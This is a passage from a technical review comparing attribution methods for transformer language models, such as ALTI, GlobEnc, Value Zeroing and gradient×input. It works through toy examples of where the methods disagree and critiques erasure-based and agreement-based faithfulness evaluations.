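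Knocking out A raises the weights of B and C from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25. B then adds 1.5 to the logit instead of 0.6, and the logit rises from 1.9 to 2.5. Knockout therefore gives A a negative score, although A's own contribution to the correct answer was positive. If a researcher ranks the knockout effects by absolute size, A moves from last place to first.

Every score in the table is correct by its own definition and involves no approximation, yet the attention weights and Attn-norm rank the words in opposite orders (ρ = −1). Scores from the same family can also disagree. Value Zeroing and knockout are both interventions, but Value Zeroing agrees with Attn-norm and not with knockout. With Euclidean distance, Value Zeroing would equal Attn-norm exactly in this example, because deleting a contribution moves the sum by that contribution's length. The two scores differ in a real layer,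 where normalisation and the feed-forward network act on the sum.

### When scores must agree

Gradient×input and Value Zeroing would also match if both measured the logit. Let U be the vector that reads the logit from the output, here (1, 0). With the attention weights fixed, the logit is

o = U · (x_i + Σ_j α_j v_j)

If the attention weights are fixed and every later step is linear, setting v_j to zero lowers o by α_j v_j · U. The derivative of o with respect to v_j is α_j U, so the dot-product version of gradient×input gives the same score. If the two scores differ in a real model with frozen attention, a later non-linear step must be the cause.

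Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a more general result for gradient×input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, a version of LRP, and the removal of one input at a time, all with zero as the baseline. For each method, the scores of a set of inputs always add up to the effect of removing the whole set, whatever its size, if and only if the model behaves linearly. In that case, all five methods give identical scores.

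The formulas can disagree because one number per word cannot describe how words interact. Suppose that removing either of two words changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 1. Scores of zero for each word match the single removals but not the joint one, and scores of 0.5 match only the joint removal, so each formula's scores can match only one of these effects. Ancona and colleagues did find the methods equivalent in practice on one nearly linear model, a very shallow network for classifying film reviews. A transformer is much less likely to be close to linear, since attention alone multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

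The gradient norm can disagree with the other scores even when the model is linear. In an example from the same paper, two investments produce a total capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is larger for x₂, so an investor should put the next dollar there. But if x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, the first investment accounts for $105,000 of the total and the second for $10,000. Similarly, the logit is most sensitive to word A's value, but word B contributed more to the logit.

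### A different thing explained

C ranks first under Attn-norm and Value Zeroing because these scores depend on the whole vector. It ranks last under gradient×input because the logit does not depend on the second coordinate. Neither ranking is wrong, and a later layer might well use the second coordinate.

The choice of output affects the ranking just as much. Suppose the logit of the wrong form is the first coordinate minus half the second. A and B then raise the logits of both forms equally, while C lowers the wrong one by 0.4. For the difference between the two logits, gradient×input is 0 for A and B and 0.4 for C, so the formula now ranks C first instead of last. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses such differences to study why language models choose a wrong token over a plausible alternative.

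*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a gradient score for the smallest Llama 3.2 model, on one prompt about a person's politics, traced the possible answer "liberal" to "Columbia" and the possible answer "conservative" to "the South". Liu and colleagues also define gradient scores for two other targets, the whole predicted distribution and the model's confidence. They argue that a score for one word is a poor choice in translation, where several wordings may be equally good and the score would explain an arbitrary one.

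Norm-based scores that stop at the final representation cannot make such distinctions. Modarressi and colleagues give an example from a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The model answered yes, and GlobEnc and ALTI highlighted the words "or bolted", which had affected the representation. DecompX, which continues through the classification head, showed that these words mattered for a different label, contradiction, and were not the reason for the model's answer.

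### Attention fixed or recomputed

The negative knockout score for A has a simple explanation. Let g_j = v_j · U be the amount that word j would add to the logit if it had all the attention, and let m be the average of these amounts, weighted by attention. In the example, the g_j are 0.5, 2 and 0, and m is 0.9. A little algebra gives the two kinds of drop:

zeroing the value: α_j · g_j

knockout: α_j · (g_j − m) / (1 − α_j)

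Zeroing a value compares the word with nothing, while knockout compares it with m, the average of what the model attends to. Word A supports the correct form, but less strongly than average, so its knockout score is negative. A negative knockout score is therefore weak evidence that a word counted against the answer. The two scores can have opposite signs even for a word with a tiny attention weight, because knockout subtracts m regardless of that weight.

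Value Zeroing isolates the word's own contribution, but the head's remaining weights no longer add up to one, which never happens in normal use. Knockout keeps a proper weighted average but mixes the effect of losing one word with that of amplifying all the others. The choice matters most when a head puts nearly all its attention on one word, because blocking that word then amplifies the others most.

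Blank-out recomputes much more. Replacing a word changes its key and value, and in the next layer it also changes the keys and values of every word that attended to it. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which measures how much one step of a model's written reasoning affects a later one, removes the attention to the earlier step but keeps the keys and values of the steps in between. The paper calls the neglected changes second-order effects, which is reasonable if the steps in between make little use of the removed one. But each step in a chain of reasoning often builds on the one before, so most of a step's influence could come through the changes that the method leaves out. Masking tests also require a choice between frozen and recomputed attention.

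### Direction ignored

In the original example, the final vector has a component in the direction of every contribution. If we change the residual to (1, 2) and C's contribution to (0, −0.8), the sum becomes (1.9, 1.2).

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-norm | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| ALTI, before the scores are scaled to add up to one | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.031 |

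C's contribution has the same length as before, so Attn-norm does not change. For ALTI, the Manhattan length of the final vector is 3.1, and the distance from C's contribution to that vector is 1.9 + 2.0 = 3.9. The difference is negative, so ALTI replaces it with zero, and C drops from first place to last.

Ferrando and colleagues had an empirical reason to take direction into account. In BERT, the output vectors of an attention block all point in similar directions, but the contributions that make them up are much more spread out, especially in the early layers. Two contributions of equal length can therefore point in quite different directions relative to the output. Still, ALTI's zero for C seems hard to defend as a measure of context mixing, because a word whose contribution opposes the output still affects it. C reduced the second coordinate from 2 to 1.2, and Value Zeroing ranks this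 as the largest change of the three.

Cosine distance has the opposite limitation, because it ignores length. If C were absent from the original example, every vector would lie along the first axis. Deleting A or B would shorten the output without changing its direction, so Value Zeroing would give both a score of zero, although together they supply 0.9 of a logit of 1.9. This matters less in a full layer, because layer normalisation rescales the vector and removes most of the difference in length from the model's own computation.

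*Contribution Weights* (2026) combines the attention weight with the value vector's relative length and direction. On mathematical word problems, this combined score predicted the damage from removing tokens better than raw or value-weighted attention for every model and removal rate tested. This supports including direction in some form, but it doesn't show that a negative contribution should count as zero.

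### Small and large changes

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to a vector, while erasing a word is a large change. Their results differ wherever the output curves. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a query of 4x is multiplied by a key of 5x, giving 20x². At x = 3 the product is 180, so setting x to zero reduces it by 180. But the derivative at x = 3 is 120, so gradient×input gives 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true effect.

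Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, write the error of such a linear estimate as

½ Δᵀ H Δ

where Δ is the change in the input vectors and H is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between the two inputs. In the example, H is 40 and Δ is 3, which gives an error of 180, as it should. The error grows with the square of the change, so a gradient may predict the effect of a small nudge very well and the effect of deleting the word badly.

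Methods that use a baseline avoid some of this error, but not always. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates Integrated Gradients closely, except in networks that multiply two quantities. Their example is the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 the output is 1, but the form of DeepLIFT they analysed gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2. AttnLRP corrects this double counting by halving.

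Pramanik and colleagues argue that gradients can be zero even when a word matters. Their example is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at the input (0, 0). The unit is inactive there, so the gradient is zero, but raising x₁ to 2.1 gives an output of 0.1. Integrated Gradients also returns zero if the baseline is (−1, −1), because the unit is inactive along the whole path.

The argument is right about the plain gradient, but less convincing about Integrated Gradients. The output is zero at both the baseline and the input, so the two words contributed nothing relative to that baseline, and scores of zero are correct. The change to 2.1 moves x₁ away from the baseline, so it shows what a stronger signal would do, not what the actual word did. Pramanik and colleagues propose adding second derivatives to the score. These help with smooth curves, but in this example they are also zero because the ReLU is flat there.

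In another case, the gradient is zero for every word in every model. Liu and colleagues point out that the KL divergence between the original and changed predictions, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. The unchanged input is therefore a minimum, where the gradient must be zero. Cosine distance has the same property, so a version of Value Zeroing that used the distance's first derivative would score every word zero. Liu and colleagues instead use the curvature at the minimum, which they can calculate from the model's output probabilities without a second backward pass.

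### Redundant words

In "These pictures [MASK] not disgust Anne", both "these" and "pictures" show that the subject is plural. If a model uses both, blanking out either one may have no effect, because the other still gives the answer. A simple function captures the situation:

f = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1

Here a and b are the amounts of plural evidence from the two words, and the output cannot exceed 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* uses a small network with this behaviour to criticise both gradients and erasure. The common scores give:

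| Score | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing one word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient×input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Norm of the contribution | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the output is min(1, a + b), and a and b are both 1. Erasing a leaves the output at 1, so its intervention score is 0. The gradient is also 0, because a + b is above the limit. Integrated Gradients raises both inputs together from zero. The gradient is 1 until their sum reaches 1, halfway along the path, and 0 after that, so each input scores 0.5. The norms measure the inputs before the limit applies, so each input scores 1.

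Here, a score of zero from erasure or gradients correctly predicts what happens if one word is removed. The score is useful for checking whether a prediction depends on a single word, but it doesn't show which words the model used. The reverse problem arises when the model needs both words, as in f = min(a, b). With a = 2 and b = 1, erasing either word lowers the output by 1, so erasure gives them equal scores. The gradient, Integrated Gradients from zero and the basic rule of DeepLIFT give all the credit to b, the smaller value.

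Ancona and colleagues observed the effect of redundancy in a network that classifies images of handwritten digits. They removed pixels in order of their scores. At first, the output changed more when the scores came from removing each pixel alone. After about 20 pixels, it changed more with the ranking from Integrated Gradients. Many of the top pixels in that ranking had little effect when removed alone but a considerable effect when removed together.

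Attention can create redundancy of its own. In an example from Edin and colleagues, a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Blocking the first position moves all the weight to the second, which holds the same value, so the output stays at 1. The same happens the other way round. Only blocking both changes the result. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and prove that it also affects gradients. If a_j is the dot product of query and key before the softmax, and g_k is the derivative of the output with respect to the attention weight α_k, then

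∂o/∂a_j = α_j Σ_k α_k (g_j − g_k)

When all the positions with substantial weights have nearly the same g, the gradient is close to zero, because every difference in the sum is either close to zero or has a tiny weight. In the linear example at the start of the section, the gradient equals the knockout score multiplied by 1 − α_j, so it is close to zero whenever the knockout score is. Value Zeroing avoids this problem at this step. Zeroing either of the two values lowers the head's output from 1 to 0.5, because its attention weight is not redistributed to the other position.

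Layer normalisation can also hide the effect of removing a contribution. The removal usually shortens the vector, and the normalisation then scales up the rest. Knockout, blank-out and ordinary gradients take this rescaling into account, but norm-based scores and LRP do not, because they hold the standard deviation constant.

Self-repair is common in real models. Edin and colleagues found cases in every input among the most influential 1% of attention weights, averaging between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Their remedy flattens the softmax during the backward pass, which approximates the effect of changing several attention scores at once. However, their tests suggest that self-repair is not the main reason why ordinary gradients rank words badly. They measured comprehensiveness, the probability lost when the top-scored tokens are removed, for the 3-billion-parameter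 Llama 3.2 model on yes/no questions. With all their corrections, it was 0.72. Removing the self-repair correction left it unchanged, while removing the frozen normalisation lowered it to 0.49 and removing the halving of products lowered it to 0.47. Most of the other models and datasets showed a similar pattern.

Edin and colleagues also accept that the joint effect is not always the right one to measure. They compare redundancy to a firing squad, where stopping one soldier would not save the prisoner. Whether each soldier counts as a cause depends on what one wants to know, and the same is true of the words "these" and "pictures".

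### Signs lost in rollout

Rollout is another source of disagreement for scores that cover the whole model. Suppose B raises the logit by 0.6 on a direct route to the [MASK] position and lowers it by 0.5 on a route through another word, while A raises it by 0.3 on a single route. The net effect is 0.1 for B and 0.3 for A. If the layer scores record only the sizes of these effects, rollout gives B a score of 1.1 and A a score of 0.3, so B ranks above A instead of below it.

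Modarressi and colleagues tested how much it matters whether a method carries vectors from layer to layer, as DecompX does, or multiplies tables of norms, as GlobEnc does. To make this the main difference between the two methods, they left out DecompX's classification head and added the feed-forward network to GlobEnc. Carrying the vectors still gave clearly better results when they masked the top-scored words. This is good evidence that rollout itself loses useful information, although it does not separate the loss of sign from the loss of direction in general.

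Because no path can subtract from the total, the number of paths also affects the result. This causes the bias towards early words that Abnar and Zuidema expected in decoder-only models. *RIFT* (2026) compared attribution scores with the effects of replacing tokens and found that these effects were nearly independent of a token's position, so they don't show the same bias. Since this kind of disagreement depends on a word's position rather than the word itself, researchers can check for it by correlating the scores with position.

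## Correlation with gradients and with word erasure in encoder models

GlobEnc, ALTI and Value Zeroing all appeared in 2022 and early 2023, and each came first in the paper that introduced it. But the three papers used different reference measures. Modarressi and colleagues compared GlobEnc with gradient×input. Ferrando and colleagues removed the words that ALTI ranked highest and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* compared Value Zeroing with blank-out scores. All the models were encoders such as BERT, which are small and old by today's standards. The papers tested several of the same scores, so we can check how much the reference measure affected which score came first. GlobEnc, for example, had an average correlation of 0.77 with gradient×input but about zero with blank-out scores.

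### Gradient×input as the reference

Researchers had already used gradients to judge other scores. Jain and Wallace did so for attention weights in 2019, and Abnar and Zuidema for attention rollout in 2020. Rollout had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with gradients on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that a model classifies as positive or negative. Modarressi and colleagues added the missing parts of the layer one at a time to see which raised the correlation.

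Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) on SST-2, MNLI and HateXplain. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In HateXplain, it detects hate speech. For tasks like these, BERT puts a marker at the start of the text, and a small classifier takes the final vector at that position as input. They used rollout to score each input token's contribution to this vector, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the norm version of gradient×input for the correct class. The table gives the average Spearman correlation over the validation sentences.

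| Layer score, combined by rollout | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights with a fixed residual of one half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attn-norm | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Attn-norm with a fixed residual of one half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Attn-norm with the actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Actual residual and first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
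| GlobEnc (actual residual and both normalisations) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement comes from the value vectors and the residual connection. The size of the residual matters too, since a fixed share of one half helps Attn-norm much less than the actual vector does. Even for plain attention weights, the correlation on SST-2 rises from −0.24 to 0.19 when they are combined with GlobEnc's balance between a token's own vector and the other tokens. The step from 0.73 to 0.77 is small by comparison, but it is probably real, because GlobEnc had the highest correlation in almost every layer and the confidence intervals were narrow.

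The fall to −0.21 is strange because the first normalisation is part of the model, so including it ought to make the score more accurate. Modarressi and colleagues looked for the cause in the learned scales of the normalisations. A few entries in these scales are outliers, at least three standard deviations from the average. In BERT, the outliers of the two normalisations are negatively correlated, so one normalisation tends to shrink the entries that the other enlarges.

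An invented example shows how this could reverse a ranking. Suppose two words contribute (3, 0) and (0, 1), the first normalisation multiplies the second coordinate by 10, and the second normalisation multiplies it by 0.1. Ignoring the mean and the standard deviation, the lengths are 3 and 1 at the start, 3 and 10 after the first normalisation, and 3 and 1 after the second. A score that includes only the first normalisation therefore wrongly ranks the second word above the first.

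Modarressi and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation, but they ruled out rollout as the only cause. On 256 sentences, they compared the table for each single layer with gradients of that layer's output vectors, and the version with only the first normalisation again correlated much less with the gradients than the others did. Leaving out the few outlier dimensions and checking whether the correlation recovers would test the explanation directly.

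Rollout accounts for a large part of GlobEnc's result. On SST-2, the table for BERT's last layer correlates with gradient×input at 0.41 alone and at 0.77 when rollout combines it with the tables for the layers below. The combined correlation levels off after a few layers. Modarressi and colleagues conclude that BERT identifies the decisive words early and makes only minor adjustments later. A simpler possibility is that multiplying by one more table changes the ranking very little, whatever the later layers do with the words, because each layer mostly preserves a token's vector according to these norm-based tables.

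Using the norm version of gradient×input may also have raised the correlation. Its scores and GlobEnc's are both vector lengths, and both grow with the length of the word's own vector if everything else stays the same. A word with a long vector could therefore rank high on both lists without being important for the prediction. The signed version would have been a harder test.

### Removing the highest-scoring words

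Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by erasure. Let f(x) be the probability of the class that the model predicted for the whole text, and let r be the top k% of its tokens according to some score. The two measures are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

averaged over several values of k up to 50. If a score has found the words that the model relied on, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low, since those words alone should nearly preserve the probability.

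Besides SST-2, the tests used long film reviews (IMDB), reviews of businesses (Yelp) and Wikipedia sentences in which the model predicts whether a hidden verb is singular or plural. The table gives the results for BERT, with comprehensiveness before the slash and sufficiency after it. The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient×input are for their norm versions.

| Score | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Verb number |
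|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.255 / 0.022 | 0.372 / 0.088 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| Gradient×input | 0.199 / 0.080 | 0.197 / 0.056 | 0.081 / 0.104 | 0.279 / 0.149 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| Attention rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.108 / 0.292 |

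ALTI also had the best values on SST-2 with two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Its lead is largest on Yelp, where its comprehensiveness is more than twice that of any other score. A later comparison in the same paper gives ALTI a comprehensiveness of 0.221 on Yelp instead of 0.255, which would still be far ahead. Another version of Integrated Gradients equals ALTI on sufficiency on that dataset.

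These results limit what a correlation with gradient×input can prove, because gradient×input and erasure cannot both be the standard. On SST-2, a score that matched gradient×input perfectly would have a comprehensiveness of 0.199, well below ALTI's 0.317. If erasure is a good test, a score has to disagree with gradient×input to do better than it. ALTI's higher comprehensiveness must come from something other than faithfulness if gradient×input is the right answer.

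Ferrando and colleagues also tested separately how much ALTI gains from measuring closeness instead of length and from using Manhattan distance. With Euclidean distance, closeness to the layer's output gave a comprehensiveness of 0.300 on SST-2, compared with 0.134 for length. Switching to Manhattan distance added only 0.017 for BERT, but raised the score from 0.203 to 0.266 for RoBERTa on IMDB. Most of the gain therefore comes from measuring closeness, which takes direction into account.

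The score whose correlation with gradients fell to −0.21 in the GlobEnc experiments stops after the first normalisation. On SST-2 its comprehensiveness was 0.134, against 0.174 for GlobEnc, which adds the second. The second normalisation therefore helps on SST-2 under both gradients and erasure, but the difference is much smaller under erasure. For verb number, the score that stops early did better, with 0.273 against 0.251 for GlobEnc. Adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference. The opposed outliers seem to be a problem for measuring lengths, not a general reason why a score must cover the whole layer.

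Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether a score gives similar results for models that behave alike. They took ten BERT models that had started from different random weights and fine-tuned them on SST-2. For each pair of models, they listed the top 25% of tokens in a sentence under each model, then divided the number of tokens in both lists by the number in at least one. If each list has five tokens and they share three, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. They also calculated the rank correlation between the two models' full lists of tokens. ALTI's results were more similar across the ten models than the gradient scores' results on both measures.

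This is useful to anyone who wants stable explanations, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. Ranking words by length would give identical results for all ten models. Models that make the same predictions may also rely on different words, and a faithful score should then give different rankings. ALTI's advantage in the erasure tests is stronger evidence, since those tests at least depend on what each model does.

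### Correlation with blank-out

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* calculated the rank correlation between blank-out scores and each attribution score on its agreement sentences. Rollout combined the layer scores into one list. The gradient scores did not need this step because a gradient with respect to the input vectors already passes through every layer.

The table gives the average correlations for BERT before and after fine-tuning on the task. The last column repeats the GlobEnc study's SST-2 results for comparison.

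| Score | Blank-out, pre-trained | Blank-out, fine-tuned | Gradient×input, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 | |
| DeepLIFT | 0.20 | 0.29 | |
| Attn-norm | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 | |
| Gradient×input | 0.11 | 0.16 | |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.07 | 0.21 | |
| Attn-norm with residual | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.73 |
| Random scores | −0.01 | 0.00 | |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.77 |
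| Residual and first normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 | −0.21 |
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.11 |

Value Zeroing ranks first in both versions of BERT, but DeepLIFT is close behind, and after fine-tuning the gap is only 0.02. The result therefore gives little reason to prefer interventions over gradient scores in general, but a much stronger reason not to rely on gradient×input when choosing between norm-based scores. Adding the residual connection to Attn-norm raised the correlation with gradient×input from 0.44 to 0.73 but lowered the correlation with blank-out from 0.19 to 0.03, so using only one of these measures would lead a researcher to the opposite decision about the residual from using only the other.

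Even the highest correlation, 0.31, looks low. But suppose that a score always puts the same word first as blank-out does and orders the remaining words at random. Its average ρ for a sentence of n tokens is then

ρ = 3 / (n + 1)

A sentence such as "The pictures of some hat [MASK] scaring Marcus." has 11 tokens, counting the full stop and the two markers that BERT adds. At that length, a score that always ranks the most important word first but orders the others at random has an expected correlation of 0.25, which is no better than Value Zeroing's result. The same average could come from a score that often misses the most important word but orders the others fairly well. To distinguish these cases, we would need to know how often each score and blank-out rank the same word first.

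The correlations are also low because some scores are signed and others are not. If "hat" makes the model favour the singular, its blank-out score is negative, so it ranks at the bottom. An unsigned score, such as Value Zeroing or ALTI, ranks it near the top if the score correctly reflects its strong influence. This difference counts as an error in the comparison. DeepLIFT scores are signed unless the signs are removed, so DeepLIFT may have had an advantage here unrelated to how well it traces the model's computation.

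The paper uses "The pictures of some hat [MASK] scaring Marcus" as an example. The fine-tuned model correctly chose the plural verb, and blanking out "pictures" lowered the probability of the correct form by 0.99. Value Zeroing ranked "pictures" as the most influential word, while the gradient scores tended to highlight "hat", the attractor. The attention-based scores focused on the start-of-sentence marker, which had no function in this task.

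The gradient scores for this sentence are hard to defend as an explanation of why the model chose the plural. An unsigned gradient score for "hat" might reflect a real influence in the opposite direction, but that would not explain why "hat" ranks above the word the answer depended on. The drop of 0.99 probably overstates what "pictures" contributed by itself. With "pictures" gone, "hat" is the only noun left before the verb, and the model may have switched to the singular because of it. The blank-out score would then include both the loss of the cue word and the new influence of the attractor. DeepLIFT's average of 0.29 is also a reason not to treat this sentence as typical of all gradient scores.

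### How comparable the results are

GlobEnc's change from 0.77 to −0.01 might be due to the task rather than the reference. A film review often contains several words that support the same answer, and the classifier reads a special marker at the start, whereas an agreement sentence has a single cue word and the relevant position is the gap. But the erasure results of Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the task does not fully explain the change. On their verb-number sentences, GlobEnc had a comprehensiveness of 0.251, close to the 0.279 of gradient×input and far above the 0.108 of attention rollout, so it must have ranked some influential words near the top.

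A more likely reason is that the two kinds of erasure test depend on different parts of the ranking. Comprehensiveness depends mainly on which words rank near the top, because the procedure removes at most half of the words and their order within each removed group doesn't affect the score. A correlation with blank-out depends on the position of every token, including full stops and articles. Blank-out can also miss redundant words because it removes only one word at a time, while comprehensiveness can detect them once they are all among the removed words.

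Each research group also evaluated its own method. Researchers who propose a new score choose the datasets, the versions of the rival methods and the reference, and they are likely to understand their own method best. Even without bad faith, this makes each paper's ranking of the other methods more informative than its own method's first place. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposed neither ALTI nor GlobEnc, and it found clearly higher correlations for ALTI (0.17 and 0.19) than for GlobEnc (−0.01 and −0.09). This supports the ranking of ALTI above GlobEnc that Ferrando and colleagues reported for their own method.

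ALTI's lead over gradient scores has less independent support. In the blank-out comparison, ALTI did better than gradient×input and worse than DeepLIFT in both versions of BERT, and slightly worse than Integrated Gradients after fine-tuning. Ferrando and colleagues did not compare ALTI with DeepLIFT. None of these three papers provides a similar independent check of Value Zeroing. The blank-out comparison also covered only BERT, although the same paper repeated a separate test of alignment with the cue word on RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

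### Objections to erasure as a reference

Zaman and Belinkov (2022) argue in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that erasure makes the tests unfair as well as noisy, because it leaves unnatural sentences. Scores such as occlusion, which removes one part of the input at a time, also damage the input. If a prediction changes because the damaged sentence is unnatural, the score and the test will both reflect this accidental effect, and the score will appear more faithful than it is.

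They proposed a test that leaves sentences intact. They reasoned that a faithful method should give similar explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. A multilingual model receives an English sentence pair and its translation, and an attribution method scores the words of both. A separate program then matches words across the two languages. If it matches the English "8pm" with the German "20 Uhr", the scores of "20" and "Uhr" are added before being compared with the score of "8pm". The result is the average Spearman correlation between the English scores and the matched scores from Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French.

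Zaman and Belinkov applied this test and the usual erasure measures to two multilingual models, each fine-tuned with three random seeds to decide whether one sentence follows from another. These are some of their results for explanations of the predicted class.

| Score | Agreement across languages | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input, norm | 0.72 | 0.315 | 0.248 |
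| Gradient×input, signed mean | 0.06 | 0.295 | 0.281 |
| Integrated Gradients, norm | 0.61 | 0.310 | 0.267 |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.290 | 0.289 |
| Activation, norm | 0.70 | 0.311 | 0.321 |

Erasure scores barely differ between methods. Across the methods Zaman and Belinkov tested, the standard deviation of comprehensiveness was 0.01, compared with 0.25 for agreement across languages. They conclude that noise from unnatural inputs hides the real differences. They also point out that methods that perturb the input do relatively better under erasure than in the cross-language test, as one would expect if erasure favoured them.

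The last row of the table, however, shows a serious weakness in the new cross-language test. The activation score uses only the values inside a layer of the network. It is the same for the predicted class as for the model's error on the correct label, so it cannot explain why the model preferred one answer to another. Yet it comes second in the test with 0.70, perhaps because a word and its translation have vectors of similar relative length. The test measures consistency, and a method can be consistent because it reflects fixed properties of words.

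The same problem appears with the two versions of gradient×input. The signed mean is the dot product divided by the number of dimensions, so it ranks words exactly as the signed version of gradient×input does. Its correlation across languages is 0.06, while the norm version's is 0.72. The norm version may be far more faithful, or taking a norm may leave mostly the size of each word's vector, which is stable. The GlobEnc study used the norm version as its reference, so its high correlations may not hold for the signed version, which might rank words very differently.

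ALTI did best in the erasure tests of Ferrando and colleagues. A bias in those tests towards methods that damage the input cannot explain this, because ALTI computes its scores from one ordinary run of the model on the intact input. Erasure could still inflate ALTI's comprehensiveness if ALTI tended to select words whose removal makes a sentence especially odd. But ALTI also had the best or equal best sufficiency in all the main comparisons, which is harder to achieve by accident because the remaining words must be enough to support the original prediction.

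The objection is more relevant to Value Zeroing, which deletes a token's value vectors, while blank-out replaces the token itself. Both are interventions, unlike gradients and norms, and this similarity could explain part of Value Zeroing's small lead. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Value Zeroing works on intermediate layers and leaves the attention weights unchanged. Attn-norm also comes fairly close in the pre-trained model without deleting anything.

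Another way to deal with unnatural inputs is to train the model so that missing words are no longer unusual. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes a masked model this way so that masking can measure faithfulness. It then checks whether masked sentences still fall outside what the model has learned to handle. Finally, it masks the words that an explanation ranks highest and compares the model's performance with its performance when random words are masked. The larger the area between the two performance curves, the more faithful the explanation. This removes much of the objection about unnatural inputs for models trained this way, but it cannot settle the earlier comparisons, which used models fine-tuned differently.

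### Objections to gradients and to agreement as evaluation

Gradient scores don't require running the model on damaged sentences, but *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* questions their use as a reference because the many versions disagree considerably with one another. The main evidence for this comes from Neely and colleagues, who compared attention with five other attribution methods on five datasets. They trained each model three times and explained 500 test examples per dataset for each trained model.

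On SST-2, the average Kendall's τ between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for a recurrent network but only 0.05 for DistilBERT, a transformer. For DistilBERT, two methods that both estimate Shapley values, which divide a total fairly among its contributors, had a τ of 0.04. The only fairly high correlations for DistilBERT were between methods with closely related implementations, such as Integrated Gradients and a Shapley method built on it (0.50).

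This is a problem for anyone validating a score against one kind of gradient. Spearman's ρ is an ordinary correlation between ranks, so if two references have a ρ of zero in a sentence, a score that reaches 0.77 with one cannot exceed √(1 − 0.77²), or 0.64, with the other. The choice of reference then partly determines which score can correlate best. Modarressi and colleagues chose gradient×input because earlier studies had found it more faithful than other gradient scores. That is a reasonable basis, but it makes the evidence for GlobEnc depend on the quality of those studies.

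Neely and colleagues go further and advise researchers to stop evaluating attention-based explanations by their agreement with existing methods. They argue that it makes little sense to require a new method to agree with established ones if those do not agree with each other. In their view, comparing only the top few words does not solve the problem, because there is no obvious number of words to compare and earlier attempts had mixed results.

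Their argument against treating agreement as proof seems right, but their alternative is less convincing. They recommend trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations match their intuition about the task, possibly along with other diagnostic tests. Asking people tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. In the "hat" sentence, human intuition happens to agree with blank-out, but people would still choose the subject if the model had relied on the attractor.

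Jukić and colleagues replied in the same year, arguing for Pearson's correlation instead of Kendall's τ. With this change, the average agreement between four gradient and propagation methods on SST-2 rose from 0.15 to 0.28 for DistilBERT. Part of this rise is a difference in scale, since τ is usually smaller than Pearson's correlation for the same pair of lists. Because 0.28 is still low, the choice of statistic can explain some of the low agreement but not most of it.

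Their second reply concerns the model instead of the statistic. They suspected that a token's final vector often contains so much information about the rest of the sentence that importance can't be clearly attributed to single words. To reduce this mixing, they added a training penalty for the distance between each token's final vector and its original word vector. Average agreement for DistilBERT on SST-2 rose from 0.28 to 0.60, while its F1 score fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. Agreement also rose on the other three datasets.

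So the same formulas can agree much better on one model than on another that performs about equally well. Low agreement depends partly on the model, so a disagreement between two formulas on BERT doesn't necessarily mean that one of them is bad. But the experiment does not show which scores were right for the original model. The penalty produces a different model, perhaps one that is easier to explain, and all four methods belong to related families that could share the same errors. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is useful only if most of the methods are close to the truth, which they cannot verify, and they recommend using it only alongside other tests.

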